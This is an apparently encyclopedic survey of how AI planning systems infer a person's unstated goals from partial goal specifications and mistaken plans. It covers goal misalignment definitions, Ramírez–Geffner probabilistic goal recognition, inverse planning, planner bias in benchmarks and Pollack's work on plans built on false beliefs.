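# Inferring a human's unstated goals from a partial goal specification and observed plans

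## What is the problem, and how does it differ from classical planning?

Inferring unstated goals is a problem in artificial intelligence that lies between automated planning and AI alignment. A person gives an AI agent a task but describes only part of the result they want, and the agent has to work out the rest. Often the person also supplies a plan, a list of steps they believe would achieve that result. If they are wrong about what the agent can do, the plan fails, but it still provides information about the result they wanted. Researchers call the agent a robot, whether it is a household machine or a chatbot.

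*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gave the problem its present form and illustrated it with a user who asks a household robot to make a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, and a robot that made tea the easiest way would use them. The user wants good leaves but doesn't say so, either because they forgot or because it never occurred to them that anyone would use the others. They do suggest a plan: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot may be able to get the good leaves some other way, but it has no reason to look for one unless it first infers from the user's plan that the leaves matter.

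### The vocabulary of planning

Classical planning is the search for a sequence of actions in a world where the agent knows the starting situation and every action has one predictable result. It describes the world using fluents, which are facts that are true or false at a given moment, such as "tea is made" or "the ladder is next to the cupboard". A state is the set of fluents that are true at that moment. With n fluents, 2ⁿ states are possible, so ten fluents already allow 1,024.

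An action has three parts. Its preconditions are the fluents that must be true before the agent can perform it, its add effects are the fluents it makes true, and its delete effects are the fluents it makes false. "Climb the ladder" might have the preconditions "the ladder is next to the cupboard" and "the robot is on the floor", the add effect "the robot is on the ladder" and the delete effect "the robot is on the floor". If D stands for the domain model, meaning the fluents together with the available actions, then performing action a in state s produces the state

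T(a, s, D) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

In words: check the preconditions, remove what the action deletes, put in what it adds. If a precondition is missing, the result is undefined. For a sequence of actions the agent applies the first action, then applies the remaining ones to the state it has reached:

T(⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩, s, D) = T(⟨a₂, …, aₖ⟩, T(a₁, s, D), D).

Mechergui and Sreedharan print the formula with the actions in reverse order, so that a₁ is applied to the outcome of all the later actions. Read literally, this means the robot brews the tea before fetching the leaves. Their argument does not depend on this notational error, but later papers have copied the formula.

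A planning problem consists of a domain model D, an initial state I and a goal G, which is a set of fluents. A plan is a sequence of actions π whose final state contains the goal, so that T(π, I, D) ⊇ G. Each action may have a cost, and a plan is optimal when no other valid plan costs less. The works on goal alignment mostly give every action a cost of one, so the cost of a plan is its length. In practice, planning programs read the problem from two files written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file holds the types of object, the predicates and the actions, and the problem file holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal (Mechergui 2024, *Goal Alignment*, a master's thesis with the same title as the paper).

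Every goal in classical planning is partial in the harmless sense that it fixes a few fluents and leaves the others open. A planner given the goal "tea is made" may leave the ladder anywhere and use any leaves, because by convention whoever wrote the goal does not care about what it leaves open. This convention causes the trouble in the kitchen, because the planner cannot distinguish a user with an unstated preference about the leaves from one with no preference.

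When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers replace the planning problem with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent cannot predict which states it will reach, it needs a policy, which assigns an action to every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. To represent goals, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) uses a small positive reward in the goal states and zero everywhere else, so a policy has value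 only to the extent that it reaches the goal.

### Two models of one robot

Classical planning uses a single model, which everyone involved assumes is correct. The tea story needs two models. The robot plans with the robot model, which consists of its domain model D_R and initial state I_R. The human model, written D_H and I_H, is what the human believes the robot's actions and situation to be. Despite its name, the human model describes the robot, and it may be wrong. In the kitchen, the human believes the robot can climb a ladder, so D_H contains a ladder-climbing action that D_R lacks.

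The idea comes from human-aware planning, a line of research on agents that take account of what people expect of them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that such an agent needs at least an approximation of both the human's own task and goals and what the human believes the agent's task and goals to be. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, similarly distinguish a person's mental model from their physical capabilities. In *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), the human judges the robot's plans by a single mental model and assumes it describes the task accurately, although it may differ from the robot's model in the actions, the initial state or the goal.

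Papers vary in which parts of the two models they allow to differ. Tulli and colleagues allow only the transition function, which specifies the outcomes of actions, to differ. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), which studies language models, keeps the actions identical in its tests and gives the human false beliefs about the initial state. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow both kinds of error in their definitions. They also note that a human might describe how they would do the task themselves, in which case the robot should interpret the plan using the human's model of their own abilities.

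With these pieces the failure in the kitchen has an exact description. Let G_H be the stated goal and G* the true goal, which contains everything in G_H and possibly more. Mechergui and Sreedharan define G_H as misaligned with G*, for a given D_R and I_R, if there is some sequence of actions π such that

T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G_H but T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊉ G*.

The robot can do everything the human asked for and still not give them what they want. In the tea example, G_H is {tea is made} and G* is {tea is made, the leaves are good}. If the robot takes the poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard and brews them, it reaches a state that satisfies G_H but not G*. One such plan is enough to make the request misaligned.

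The definition does not mention the human model. Misalignment depends on the request, the wish and what the robot can do, while the human's mistaken beliefs only help explain how the bad request arose and how to repair it. An incomplete request can still be aligned. If the house contained only good leaves, "make tea" would be aligned, because every plan for tea would also satisfy the unspoken part of the wish. If the robot can make tea but cannot get the good leaves, the request is misaligned and no amount of inference will let the robot fulfil the wish. The most it can do is find this out and tell the user. A request that the robot cannot satisfy in any way counts as aligned, but only because there is no plan that satisfies the request and fails the wish.

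The definition is also strict, because a single plan that meets the request but misses the wish makes the goal misaligned, even if no sensible robot would choose that plan. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a companion paper on MDPs, uses a narrower test. There the human expects the robot to visit or avoid certain states, and writes a reward function that would meet those expectations if the human's model were right. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks at least one expectation. Suppose the good leaves were the closest ones. The goal "tea is made" would still be misaligned under the strict definition, since a longer plan could use the poor leaves. A reward for making tea quickly would pass the narrower test, since the best policy uses the good leaves. The choice between the tests depends on how far one trusts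 the robot to optimise, and the stricter one makes sense for a robot that may return any valid plan.

The companion paper also gives a small example of the harm a supervisor's wrong model can do. An agent faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can no longer act once it reaches either. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, and so picks a reward function that favours the wrong one. The agent presses that switch and ends up in the unsafe state. The agent could easily have done what the supervisor wanted. If the supervisor had been able to name the safe end state as a goal, the agent would have used its own correct model to choose the right switch.

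Much of the work on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their users really want, concerns the difficulty of writing good reward functions. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people are bad at writing them and naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals, which is part of the case for studying the problem with goals. They deliberately remove the difficulty of writing reward functions by using goals and predictable actions. The human can still make mistakes, because they choose the goal based on what they think the robot will do with it.

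### Three problems compared

This problem shares parts of its set-up with two older ones, classical planning and goal recognition. In goal recognition, an observer infers an agent's goal by watching it act.

| Problem | Given | Sought | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | One model, taken as correct, and a complete goal | A plan | The plan ends in a state that contains the goal |
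| Goal recognition | Observed actions, a model of the agent that performs them, and a list of candidate goals | The agent's goal | The observer picks out the goal the agent really has |
| Inferring unstated goals | A robot model and a human model, a partial goal, a plan that may be unworkable, and the chance to ask the human questions | A plan for the robot | The plan ends in a state that contains the true goal, after as few questions as possible |

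Of the two, goal recognition is the closer match, since it also infers goals from actions. The method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), for example, infers goals from actions as they happen, even when the agent's plan is going to fail, but it chooses from a finite set of goals fixed beforehand. According to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the standard approaches observe passively and update a probability for each candidate goal, which works poorly when many goals begin with the same actions. The tea robot avoids that difficulty because it is given a whole plan from the start. Its difficulty is that nobody has carried out the plan, or could, since the plan makes sense only in a world the user imagines.

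Papers differ on the last cell of the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan require only that the robot's final state contain the true goal. A robot may meet this standard without learning which facts the human cared about, by bringing about more than was necessary. Sikes and Sreedharan set the harder task of identifying the true goal exactly, with nothing missing or extra. The first standard is surely sufficient for someone who wants a cup of tea, but the second is a better measure of whether a system has understood the request.

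### Why the plan is evidence and not an instruction

The robot shouldn't treat the ladder plan as an order, because it would stop at the foot of the ladder. It also shouldn't discard the plan as impossible and go back to the stated goal, because it would then make tea with the poor leaves. Even a plan that the robot can execute is unsafe to treat as an order, because the same actions may have different effects in the robot's world than in the human's and so lead to a different state.

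The plan is useful because of an assumption that much of the alignment literature shares, that people who cannot fully specify what they want can still recognise a state that satisfies them and can often reason about how to get there. If so, the user's plan leads to a satisfactory state in the world as the user imagines it. The robot can therefore simulate the plan in the human model, where climbing the ladder works, and inspect the final state, in which the tea contains good leaves. It then has to achieve that outcome in its own way, which may look nothing like what the user described. Explicable planning, an older technique, instead prioritises matching the behaviour that people expect.

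The imagined state also includes the facts that the ladder stands next to the cupboard and that the robot has used it. The user almost certainly does not care about either, but nothing in the state marks the leaves as the purpose of the plan and the ladder as only a way to reach them. The robot has to work out which of these facts belong to the true goal.

Users sometimes care how the robot does a task. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that inference over final states can still capture this, because a designer can encode a condition on how the task is done as a fluent that stays true afterwards, such as "the robot has used the ladder". This works, but each such fluent adds a fact for the robot to consider and perhaps ask about.

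### Why people leave goals unstated

The simplest reason people leave a goal unstated is that they forget to mention it. The tea drinker would have said "good leaves" if they had thought of it. A similar reason is that they think it is too obvious to mention. Sikes and Sreedharan describe a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay their rent and expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot takes the money from the customer's current account at once, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer may have forgotten the details or assumed that the chatbot knew them, and it is impossible to tell which from the request alone.

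Other goals go unstated because the person thinks they are inevitable. Someone who orders tea does not ask for it to be made with water, because they cannot imagine it made any other way. Tulli and colleagues write that people leave out what seems "obvious, unavoidable, or not worth mentioning", and give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist does not know that the city has a metro and expects to walk past certain landmarks, across the river and through the centre. They may want to see those landmarks as much as the museum, but they do not ask to because they think every route passes them. The agent sends them by metro, so they miss the landmarks.

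Conversely, a person may strongly want something not to happen but leave this unsaid because they think it cannot happen. Mechergui and Sreedharan's work on expectation alignment gives the example of a robot that jumps onto the table, which a person would forbid if they believed it possible. Goals can express such prohibitions using fluents for negated facts, such as "the robot has stayed off the table", so the formal definition of misalignment also covers unwanted side effects.

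The reason a person omits a goal determines what would reveal it. Someone who simply forgot a goal might well remember it when asked a general question such as "are you sure you only need tea?", so Mechergui and Sreedharan seem to go too far when they say such a question is bound to fail. They are right about the water and the table, because the person can reread the request as often as they like and find nothing missing. That person could still answer a question about one particular fact, such as whether they would mind tea made without water. In both *Goal Alignment* and the language-model study, the experimenters created the partial goal by randomly deleting facts from a complete one. This imitates forgetting fairly well, but it is a poor imitation of users who leave a goal unstated because of what they believe about the robot.

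In *Human-Aware AI* (2023), Sreedharan gives a more general account of how a system's behaviour can differ from what a person expects. He identifies three asymmetries between the person and the system, in knowledge, inferential ability and vocabulary, which also organise his doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022). He developed them to explain a robot's behaviour to people. The work on goal alignment applies the same analysis in reverse, to infer what people expected from what they say.

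The ladder example involves an asymmetry in knowledge, because the user has a false belief about what the robot can do. An asymmetry in inferential ability can lead to the same bad cup of tea without any false belief. A user might know where both kinds of leaves are and what the robot can reach, but not work out that the shortest plan uses the poor ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan add that people are known to be bad with probabilities and can overlook some of the paths a robot might take, so even a user with a correct model of the robot may mispredict what it will do. Poor reasoning also affects how to interpret the user's plan, which may not reach their goal even in the world they imagine.

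The formal problem leaves out differences in vocabulary between the human and the robot. Under the definitions above, both use the same set of fluents, and the robot already has the human model. Both assumptions are common in human-aware planning, and Mechergui and Sreedharan point to methods for relaxing the first. The first is still a large assumption, because many modern systems learn internal representations that, as Sreedharan and colleagues observe, may not translate directly into human terms. If the robot has no fluent for the quality of tea leaves, it cannot distinguish the state that good leaves lead to from the state that poor leaves lead to, and neither the user's plan nor any question it could ask them will reveal the difference.

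## How are goals inferred from observed actions?

The traditional way to infer a goal from actions is to look the actions up in a plan library, a list of the known ways to achieve each goal. An entry for tea might consist of boiling water, taking leaves from the cupboard and pouring the water over them. An observer who sees someone boil water finds the entries that contain this step, perhaps tea and pasta, and waits for the next step to decide between them. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites Kautz and Allen's *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986) as its example of the approach. Kautz and Allen treated recognition as deduction. They assumed that the library contains every way of performing a task, so an observed step must belong to one of the listed tasks that include it, and further steps rule some of those tasks out. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*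 (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) explains that other libraries break tasks into subtasks or describe plans with grammar rules, which makes recognition resemble parsing a sentence.

An observer using a plan library can only recognise plans that somebody has put in it. If the library's author never thought of using a ladder to make tea, a person who fetches one matches no entry, and the observer learns nothing from the person's most revealing action. Libraries also work poorly when people pursue two goals at once, because the steps of one plan can help or spoil the other, and a list of plans doesn't record what each step requires and changes. Everyone also has to share the same library. According to *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988), researchers could use one library for all agents only by assuming that every agent's planning knowledge is valid and complete,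 which isn't true of a tea drinker who thinks the robot can climb ladders.

### Recognition by planning

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a domain model and a planner that constructs plans as needed. The observer has the domain model, the initial state, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions, which may have gaps. A plan contains the observations if the observed actions occur in it in the same order, even with other actions in between. This version of the method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for that goal contains the observations.

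One of their examples starts with six lettered blocks stacked in the order S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, later take R off E, and then pick up T. Each word takes 14 actions from the starting position. A 14-action plan for "tray" can include all three observed moves, but a plan for either of the other words would be longer if it included them. The observer therefore concludes that the word is "tray", without needing a list of plans for spelling it.

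The method fails when the agent is slightly inefficient. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a walker on an 11 by 11 grid who has six possible destinations and wanders a little on the way to one of them. No optimal route to any destination contains the walker's path, so the method rejects all six.

In 2010 they replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. The new version, which Ramírez and Geffner present in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, asks how much the observed actions would help or hinder an agent pursuing each goal. For every candidate goal G, a planner finds two costs: c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations, and c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. The difference between them is

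Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

A negative Δ means that avoiding the observed actions would make reaching G less efficient, so someone pursuing G had good reason to perform them. A positive Δ means that performing the observed actions makes reaching G less efficient.

An ordinary planner can compute both costs after a small change to the problem. The change adds a fluent for each observed action, which becomes true only if the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The fluent for the last action is therefore true only if the agent has performed the whole sequence in order. Adding this fluent to the goal forces the plan to include the sequence, and adding its negation excludes plans that do.

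The next step turns costs into probabilities. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is more likely to choose cheaper plans and that the probability falls exponentially with cost:

P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β c(G, O)) and P(¬O | G) ∝ exp(−β c(G, ¬O)).

The number β is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly the agent prefers cheaper plans. Since the agent either performs the observed sequence or doesn't, the two probabilities must sum to 1, and this gives the likelihood

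P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior P(G), which is how probable the goal was before the observer saw anything:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals G′.

Suppose two candidate goals, A and B, have equal priors, and β is 1. Achieving A costs 6 with the observed actions and 8 without them, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Achieving B costs 10 with the observed actions and 6 without them, so Δ is 4 and the likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. The posterior probability of A is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.018), or about 0.98.

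That confidence depends heavily on β:

| β | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At β = 0 the agent ignores cost, so its actions carry no information about its goal and the observer keeps the prior. As β grows, the method behaves more like the strict test of 2009, although it never rejects every goal. If all the candidates require a detour, it favours the one with the smallest. The result also depends on the prior. At β = 1, an observer who initially gave A a 10% chance would end up at about 84% instead of 98%.

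The new method gives a sensible answer for the wandering walker. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. After six steps, reaching destination A costs 7 + 3√2 with the observed path and 1 + 5√2 without it, a detour of about 3.2. For destination C the detour is only about 0.8, so with β = 1 the walk is about seven and a half times as likely if the destination is C as if it is A. The leading candidates are A, B and C at the start, and C and D after seven steps. By the eleventh step, only E, the true destination, is likely.

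Comparing c(G, O) with the cost of the best plan of any kind would discard useful evidence. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is upwards. Its three possible goals are all above it, one to the left, one directly ahead and one to the right. Moving up is part of an optimal route to each goal, so it adds no cost to any of them. However, an agent heading left or right could have started with a sideways move at no extra cost, while an agent heading straight up would need two extra steps to avoid the observed move. With β = 1 and equal priors, the goal straight ahead gets a probability of about 0.47 and the others about 0.27 each. The method thus favours goals for which every optimal plan includes the observed action over goals that have equally good plans without it.

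The formula is an approximation because it considers only the best plan that contains the observations and the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many plans of each kind there are. If four plans for a goal are tied for best and only one contains the observations, counting plans would give the observations a probability of 1 in 4, but the formula gives 1 in 2. This matters little when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and each kind has one clearly best plan. It matters more in open spaces, where a walker has many equally short routes to the same place.

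Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including block stacking, package delivery, network intrusion and kitchen activities. They gave the program between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan for a hidden goal, then checked whether that goal was among those the program ranked most likely. With an optimal planner and at least 30% of the actions, the hidden goal was always among them in five domains, and at least 93% of the time in the kitchen domain. This standard can be generous, because several goals can tie for first place. When the program was given only 10% of the actions in the block-stacking problems, an average of six of the 20 possible goals tied.

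Accurate costs were also slow to compute. Each block-stacking problem required solving 40 planning problems, which took the optimal planner between 20 and 35 minutes on average. A fast greedy planner took less than a minute, but in the same domain it never ranked the hidden word first when given 10% of the actions, and did so only 73% of the time when given all of them. It did far better in most of the other domains. Using a fast planner is risky partly because the method depends on the difference between two costs, so an unnecessarily long plan on either side can change the sign of Δ.

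### Inverse planning in people

Cognitive scientists developed a similar method to explain how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that people assume others plan approximately rationally to reach their goals, given their beliefs about the world, and use Bayes' rule to infer those goals from observed actions. A movement is therefore evidence against a goal if it would be an inefficient way to reach it. For example, someone who walks around a table toward the kettle probably isn't after the cup on the near side.

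Their model uses Markov decision processes and scores each action separately. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q_G(s, a)), where Q_G(s, a) is the expected value of taking that action and then acting optimally towards goal G. The parameter β has the same role as in the planning method. The observer multiplies the probabilities of successive actions to get the likelihood of the whole path under each goal. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this requires computing and storing values for every action, state and goal, and that the observer must see every action from the start. Their own method needs only two planning problems per goal and allows missing actions, but it requires actions with predictable results.

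Baker and colleagues compared the model with human judgements in three experiments, in which people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged what the agents were trying to reach. They tested several versions of the model with different assumptions about goals, such as whether an agent keeps one goal throughout or can change goals on the way. The judgements supported the idea that people reason about goals in an approximately rational way, and suggested that they are flexible about what kinds of goal they consider. Two earlier papers had reached similar conclusions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, found that their model fitted adults' quantitative predictions and qualitatively explained several inferences that infants make before they can talk. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, studied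 judgements that people made both during an action and afterwards.

This is good evidence that inverse planning describes how people interpret simple movements, but weaker evidence that it recovers what an actor really wants, because a good model of human observers will also reproduce their mistakes. In the mazes, people also had only a few visible destinations to consider, which is much easier than working out which facts about a cup of tea matter to somebody.

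### What the observer takes for granted

Goal recognition usually assumes that the observer has a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. This was reasonable when the candidates were 20 words that could be spelled with blocks, but unstated goals make the list very long. If a problem has ten fluents and the person has asked for one of them, each of the other nine may or may not matter to them, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible goals. The Ramírez–Geffner method solves two planning problems per goal, so it would have to solve 1,024.

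Even with a short list of possible goals, some are impossible to distinguish. Suppose a robot watches the tea drinker make their own tea, and sees them fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard and climb it. If they only wanted tea, they could have brewed the poor leaves in two steps, whereas using the ladder takes five. With β = 1, Δ is 3 and the likelihood is about 0.05. If they wanted tea with good leaves and the ladder is the only way to reach them, every plan includes the observed actions, so the likelihood is 1. The method therefore correctly infers that the leaves matter. But the goal "tea with good leaves and the ladder next to the cupboard" also has a likelihood of 1, because every plan for the good leaves puts the ladder there. With equal priors, the two goals that include good leaves get about 49% each. More observations of the same plan would not separate them. The robot could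 only do that by using prior knowledge about what people want or by asking a question.

A second common assumption is that the actor is close to rational and that the observer knows how hard each action is for them. If the tea drinker has a bad back and climbs a ladder for the good leaves to avoid bending down for the poor ones, an observer who counts steps will wrongly infer that they prefer good tea. Changing β doesn't correct this error, because β only controls how consistently the actor favors the plans that the observer assumes are easier.

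Ramírez and Geffner keep to the classical setting, so the observer also plans with the same model as the actor. When the actor has false beliefs, the observer may compute costs for a different world from the one the actor believes in, and a sensible plan may look like a detour or seem impossible.

Masters and Vered surveyed the field's stated and implicit assumptions in 2021. One is that the actor does not know about the observer and so does not act differently because of being watched. Researchers call this keyhole recognition. Kautz (1997), in *Plan Recognition*, contrasts it with intended recognition, in which the actor chooses actions that make their intentions clear. A plan that a user gives to a robot is closer to intended recognition, since the user offers it in order to be understood. That should make it easier to interpret than behaviour observed without the actor's knowledge. But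 the user may also leave out steps they think the robot can fill in, so a missing step is weaker evidence about the user's goals than it would be in an observed plan.

Drawing on Masters and Vered's survey, Zhang and colleagues identify another implicit assumption, that the observer cannot improve its view. In their example, an observer can place one monitor on a map to find out which of two goals an actor is heading for. A monitor on the best route to both goals will almost certainly detect the actor but reveal little about the goal, while one on the route to only one goal is informative whether or not the actor passes it. In a series of grid-world tests, their active observer did significantly better than a passive one.

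### Planner bias in the test sets

Researchers usually test goal recognition on behaviour generated by a planning program, so a system can appear to understand the goal when it is only familiar with the planner. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the widely used test set that goes back to Ramírez and Geffner. This test set lacks different sequences of observations for the same goal, although real agents can reach a goal in many ways. The planners that produced the standard test sets also search in similar ways, so they tend to favour certain kinds of plan.

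To address this, they generated five different plans for each goal, hid some of the actions in each, and counted how many of the five versions a recogniser solved. They tested one leading program that uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must bring about at some point. In one of their block-stacking examples, with half the actions hidden, the program identified the right tower in only one of the five versions.

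They reported results for the whole test set at different thresholds, where the threshold is the share of the five versions that the program had to solve to get credit for a goal. With 10% of the actions visible, accuracy fell from 95% at a threshold of zero to 76% when the program had to solve all five. Positive predictive value, the share of selected goals that were correct, fell from 81% to 13%. With half the actions visible, accuracy fell from 99% to 91% and positive predictive value from 91% to 54%. With every action visible, the threshold made almost no difference.

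At a threshold of zero, even a program that fails all five versions gets credit, so one correct version out of five is a fairer starting point. From there, with 10% of the actions visible, accuracy falls from 89% to 76% and positive predictive value from 57% to 13%. Some decline is inevitable because solving five versions is harder than solving one. Accuracy also counts each rejection of a wrong goal as correct, so a program that picks only one of 20 candidates, and picks wrongly, still scores 90%.

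With 10% of the actions visible, the same program was 85% accurate on the old test set, which is within the range of the new results, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that planner bias inflated earlier scores. The stronger finding is that the program often recognises a goal from one plan and misses it in another, especially when little of either plan is visible. This matters for unstated goals because a human's plan may not resemble any plan a planner would produce.

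### Goals made of smaller goals

People often organise what they do into tasks and subtasks. A cook may chop an onion to make soup as the starter of a three-course meal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of structure, also found in plan libraries, with the probabilistic reasoning of the planning approach. It uses hierarchical task networks, which specify the ways to break each task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Unlike simple plan libraries, these networks also include the actions' preconditions and effects.

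Zhang and colleagues model how a goal produces observations in three stages. The agent first chooses how to break the task down, and a rationality parameter controls how strongly it prefers methods that take less effort. It then orders the resulting actions by choosing at random among those available at each point. Finally, the observer sees some of what the agent has done so far, without knowing how far through the plan the agent is. To estimate the likelihood of the observations given a goal, Zhang and colleagues compare the goal's most probable plan with its most probable plan that contains those observations.

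The one earlier recogniser of this type returned the goal with the lowest-cost plan that fitted the observations. Suppose the first of two goals has a very low-cost plan that doesn't fit and a moderate-cost plan that does, while the second has a single, higher-cost plan that fits. The earlier program would choose the first goal, even though someone pursuing it would have had to ignore their best option. The new framework can rank the second goal higher, because the observed actions are exactly what one would expect from someone pursuing it. But a simplified version that uses only costs has the weakness described earlier. It would give equal likelihoods to the three goals above the agent on the grid, because it compares the observed move with the best plan overall and not with the best plan that avoids the move.

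In a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals, the framework did better than the earlier recogniser early on and worse later. After 20% of the actions, its first choice was correct 10.5% of the time, against 6% for the earlier recogniser, and after 40% it led by 44% to 32.6%. The earlier recogniser led by 80.9% to 75.5% after 60% of the actions, and by 91.5% to 80.3% after 80%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test data, which came from planners that minimise cost and so fit the earlier recogniser's assumptions. That explanation is plausible, and would make this another case of planner bias.

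They emphasise that their program's three best guesses included the true meal 71.8% of the time after 40% of the actions, but the earlier program offers only one guess, so the comparison is uneven. The comparison is also uneven in the Monroe domain, a standard benchmark for plan recognition. After 10% of the actions, the new program's three best guesses included the true goal 65% of the time, while the earlier program's single guess was correct 30% of the time. Both reached 100% after 30% of the actions. The new program took about 24 seconds per kitchen problem, compared with 5 for the earlier one.

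The last test concerned actions unrelated to the goal. The researchers took a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, which the earlier program recognised correctly, and inserted one action, adding milk to a second pan. The program then inferred that the cook was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the inserted action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pan, the program found no explanation at all. In theory, the new framework keeps carbonara possible in both cases because it allows for stray actions, though they lower the likelihood. The researchers could not test this directly because they had no planner that could insert unrelated actions into a plan.

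## What does a plan reveal when the human is wrong about the robot?

Someone who knows that a shop closed last week may be puzzled to see a neighbour walking towards it with an empty bag. The walk makes sense once the observer realises the neighbour hasn't heard about the closure. Standard goal recognition cannot make this inference, because it evaluates the actor's behaviour using the observer's model of the world.

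Dialogue researchers met this problem early, since people who ask for help often have a plan that won't work. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, examined programs that answered questions by inferring the plan behind them. A typical rule was that if a person wants some fact to be true, they may want to perform an action whose precondition is that fact. Pollack objected that the rule doesn't specify who believes the fact is a precondition. If only the observer believes it, the person may have no such plan. If the person believes it, the observer needs a way to find that out. The programs didn't distinguish these cases because they used a single list of actions to represent what both parties believed.

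### Plans as beliefs

Pollack's solution was to treat a plan as a state of mind rather than a sequence of actions that works. Her example is a plan to find out how a friend, Kathy, is feeling by calling the hospital and asking for her room. If Kathy has gone home, the call will fail, but the caller still has a plan. By her definition, a person has a plan if they believe that they can perform each act, that the acts together will achieve their aim, and that each act plays a part, and if they intend to perform the acts for that reason. The plan is invalid if any of these beliefs is false.

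Pollack's main example is a computer user who wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to make the file readable only by faculty members. If the system has no such setting, the plan includes an impossible step, and Pollack calls it unexecutable. A helpful answer would tell the user that the setting doesn't exist and suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory, which would also keep Tom out. Similarly, the tea robot has to give up the ladder and get the good leaves another way.

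Or the setting may exist but fail to stop Tom, because he is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to him. Pollack calls this plan ill-formed, meaning that its acts won't achieve the user's aim. But if the observer thinks the user knows that Tom is on the faculty, the question is incoherent, because the observer cannot see why the user would expect the setting to keep him out.

An ill-formed plan differs from an incoherent one in that the observer can explain the mistake. Pollack therefore requires the observer to attribute to the user both a plan and beliefs that would make it seem reasonable. The user may understand file permissions but not know that Tom is the system manager, or may know Tom's job but not that system managers are exempt from those permissions. The user needs to be told whichever fact they are missing.

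Pollack built a small demonstration program, SPIRIT, that handled a few examples about computer mail. It covered only plans in which performing one act amounts to performing the next, as typing a command amounts to deleting a message. The ladder plan is outside its scope because placing the ladder only makes it possible to climb. The user in the mail example also states their aim. Pollack's work therefore shows how to interpret a mistaken plan, but is much less helpful for finding a goal that nobody has mentioned. In *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, Konolige and Pollack later developed a system of arguments in which an observer can state why one interpretation of an actor's beliefs and intentions is better than another, again without assuming that the plan is correct.

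### Recognition from the actor's point of view

Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, combined Pollack's idea with recognition by planning. "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and belief. Their observer keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what the actor believes. In their example, Alice buys a cake and sets off for a party, but she has the wrong address. Her plan is ill-formed because it would achieve her goal if her beliefs were true, but not if the observer's were. If she bought the cake and threw it away, her plan would be incoherent because it wouldn't achieve her goal under either set of beliefs.

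To find Alice's goal, Shvo and colleagues use Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison with one change. The planner looks for plans after which Alice believes the cake is at the party, rather than plans that actually bring it there, so the plan that leaves her on the wrong doorstep is included. The same technique can recognise goals about beliefs, such as keeping the host from knowing about the cake by hiding it in a bag.

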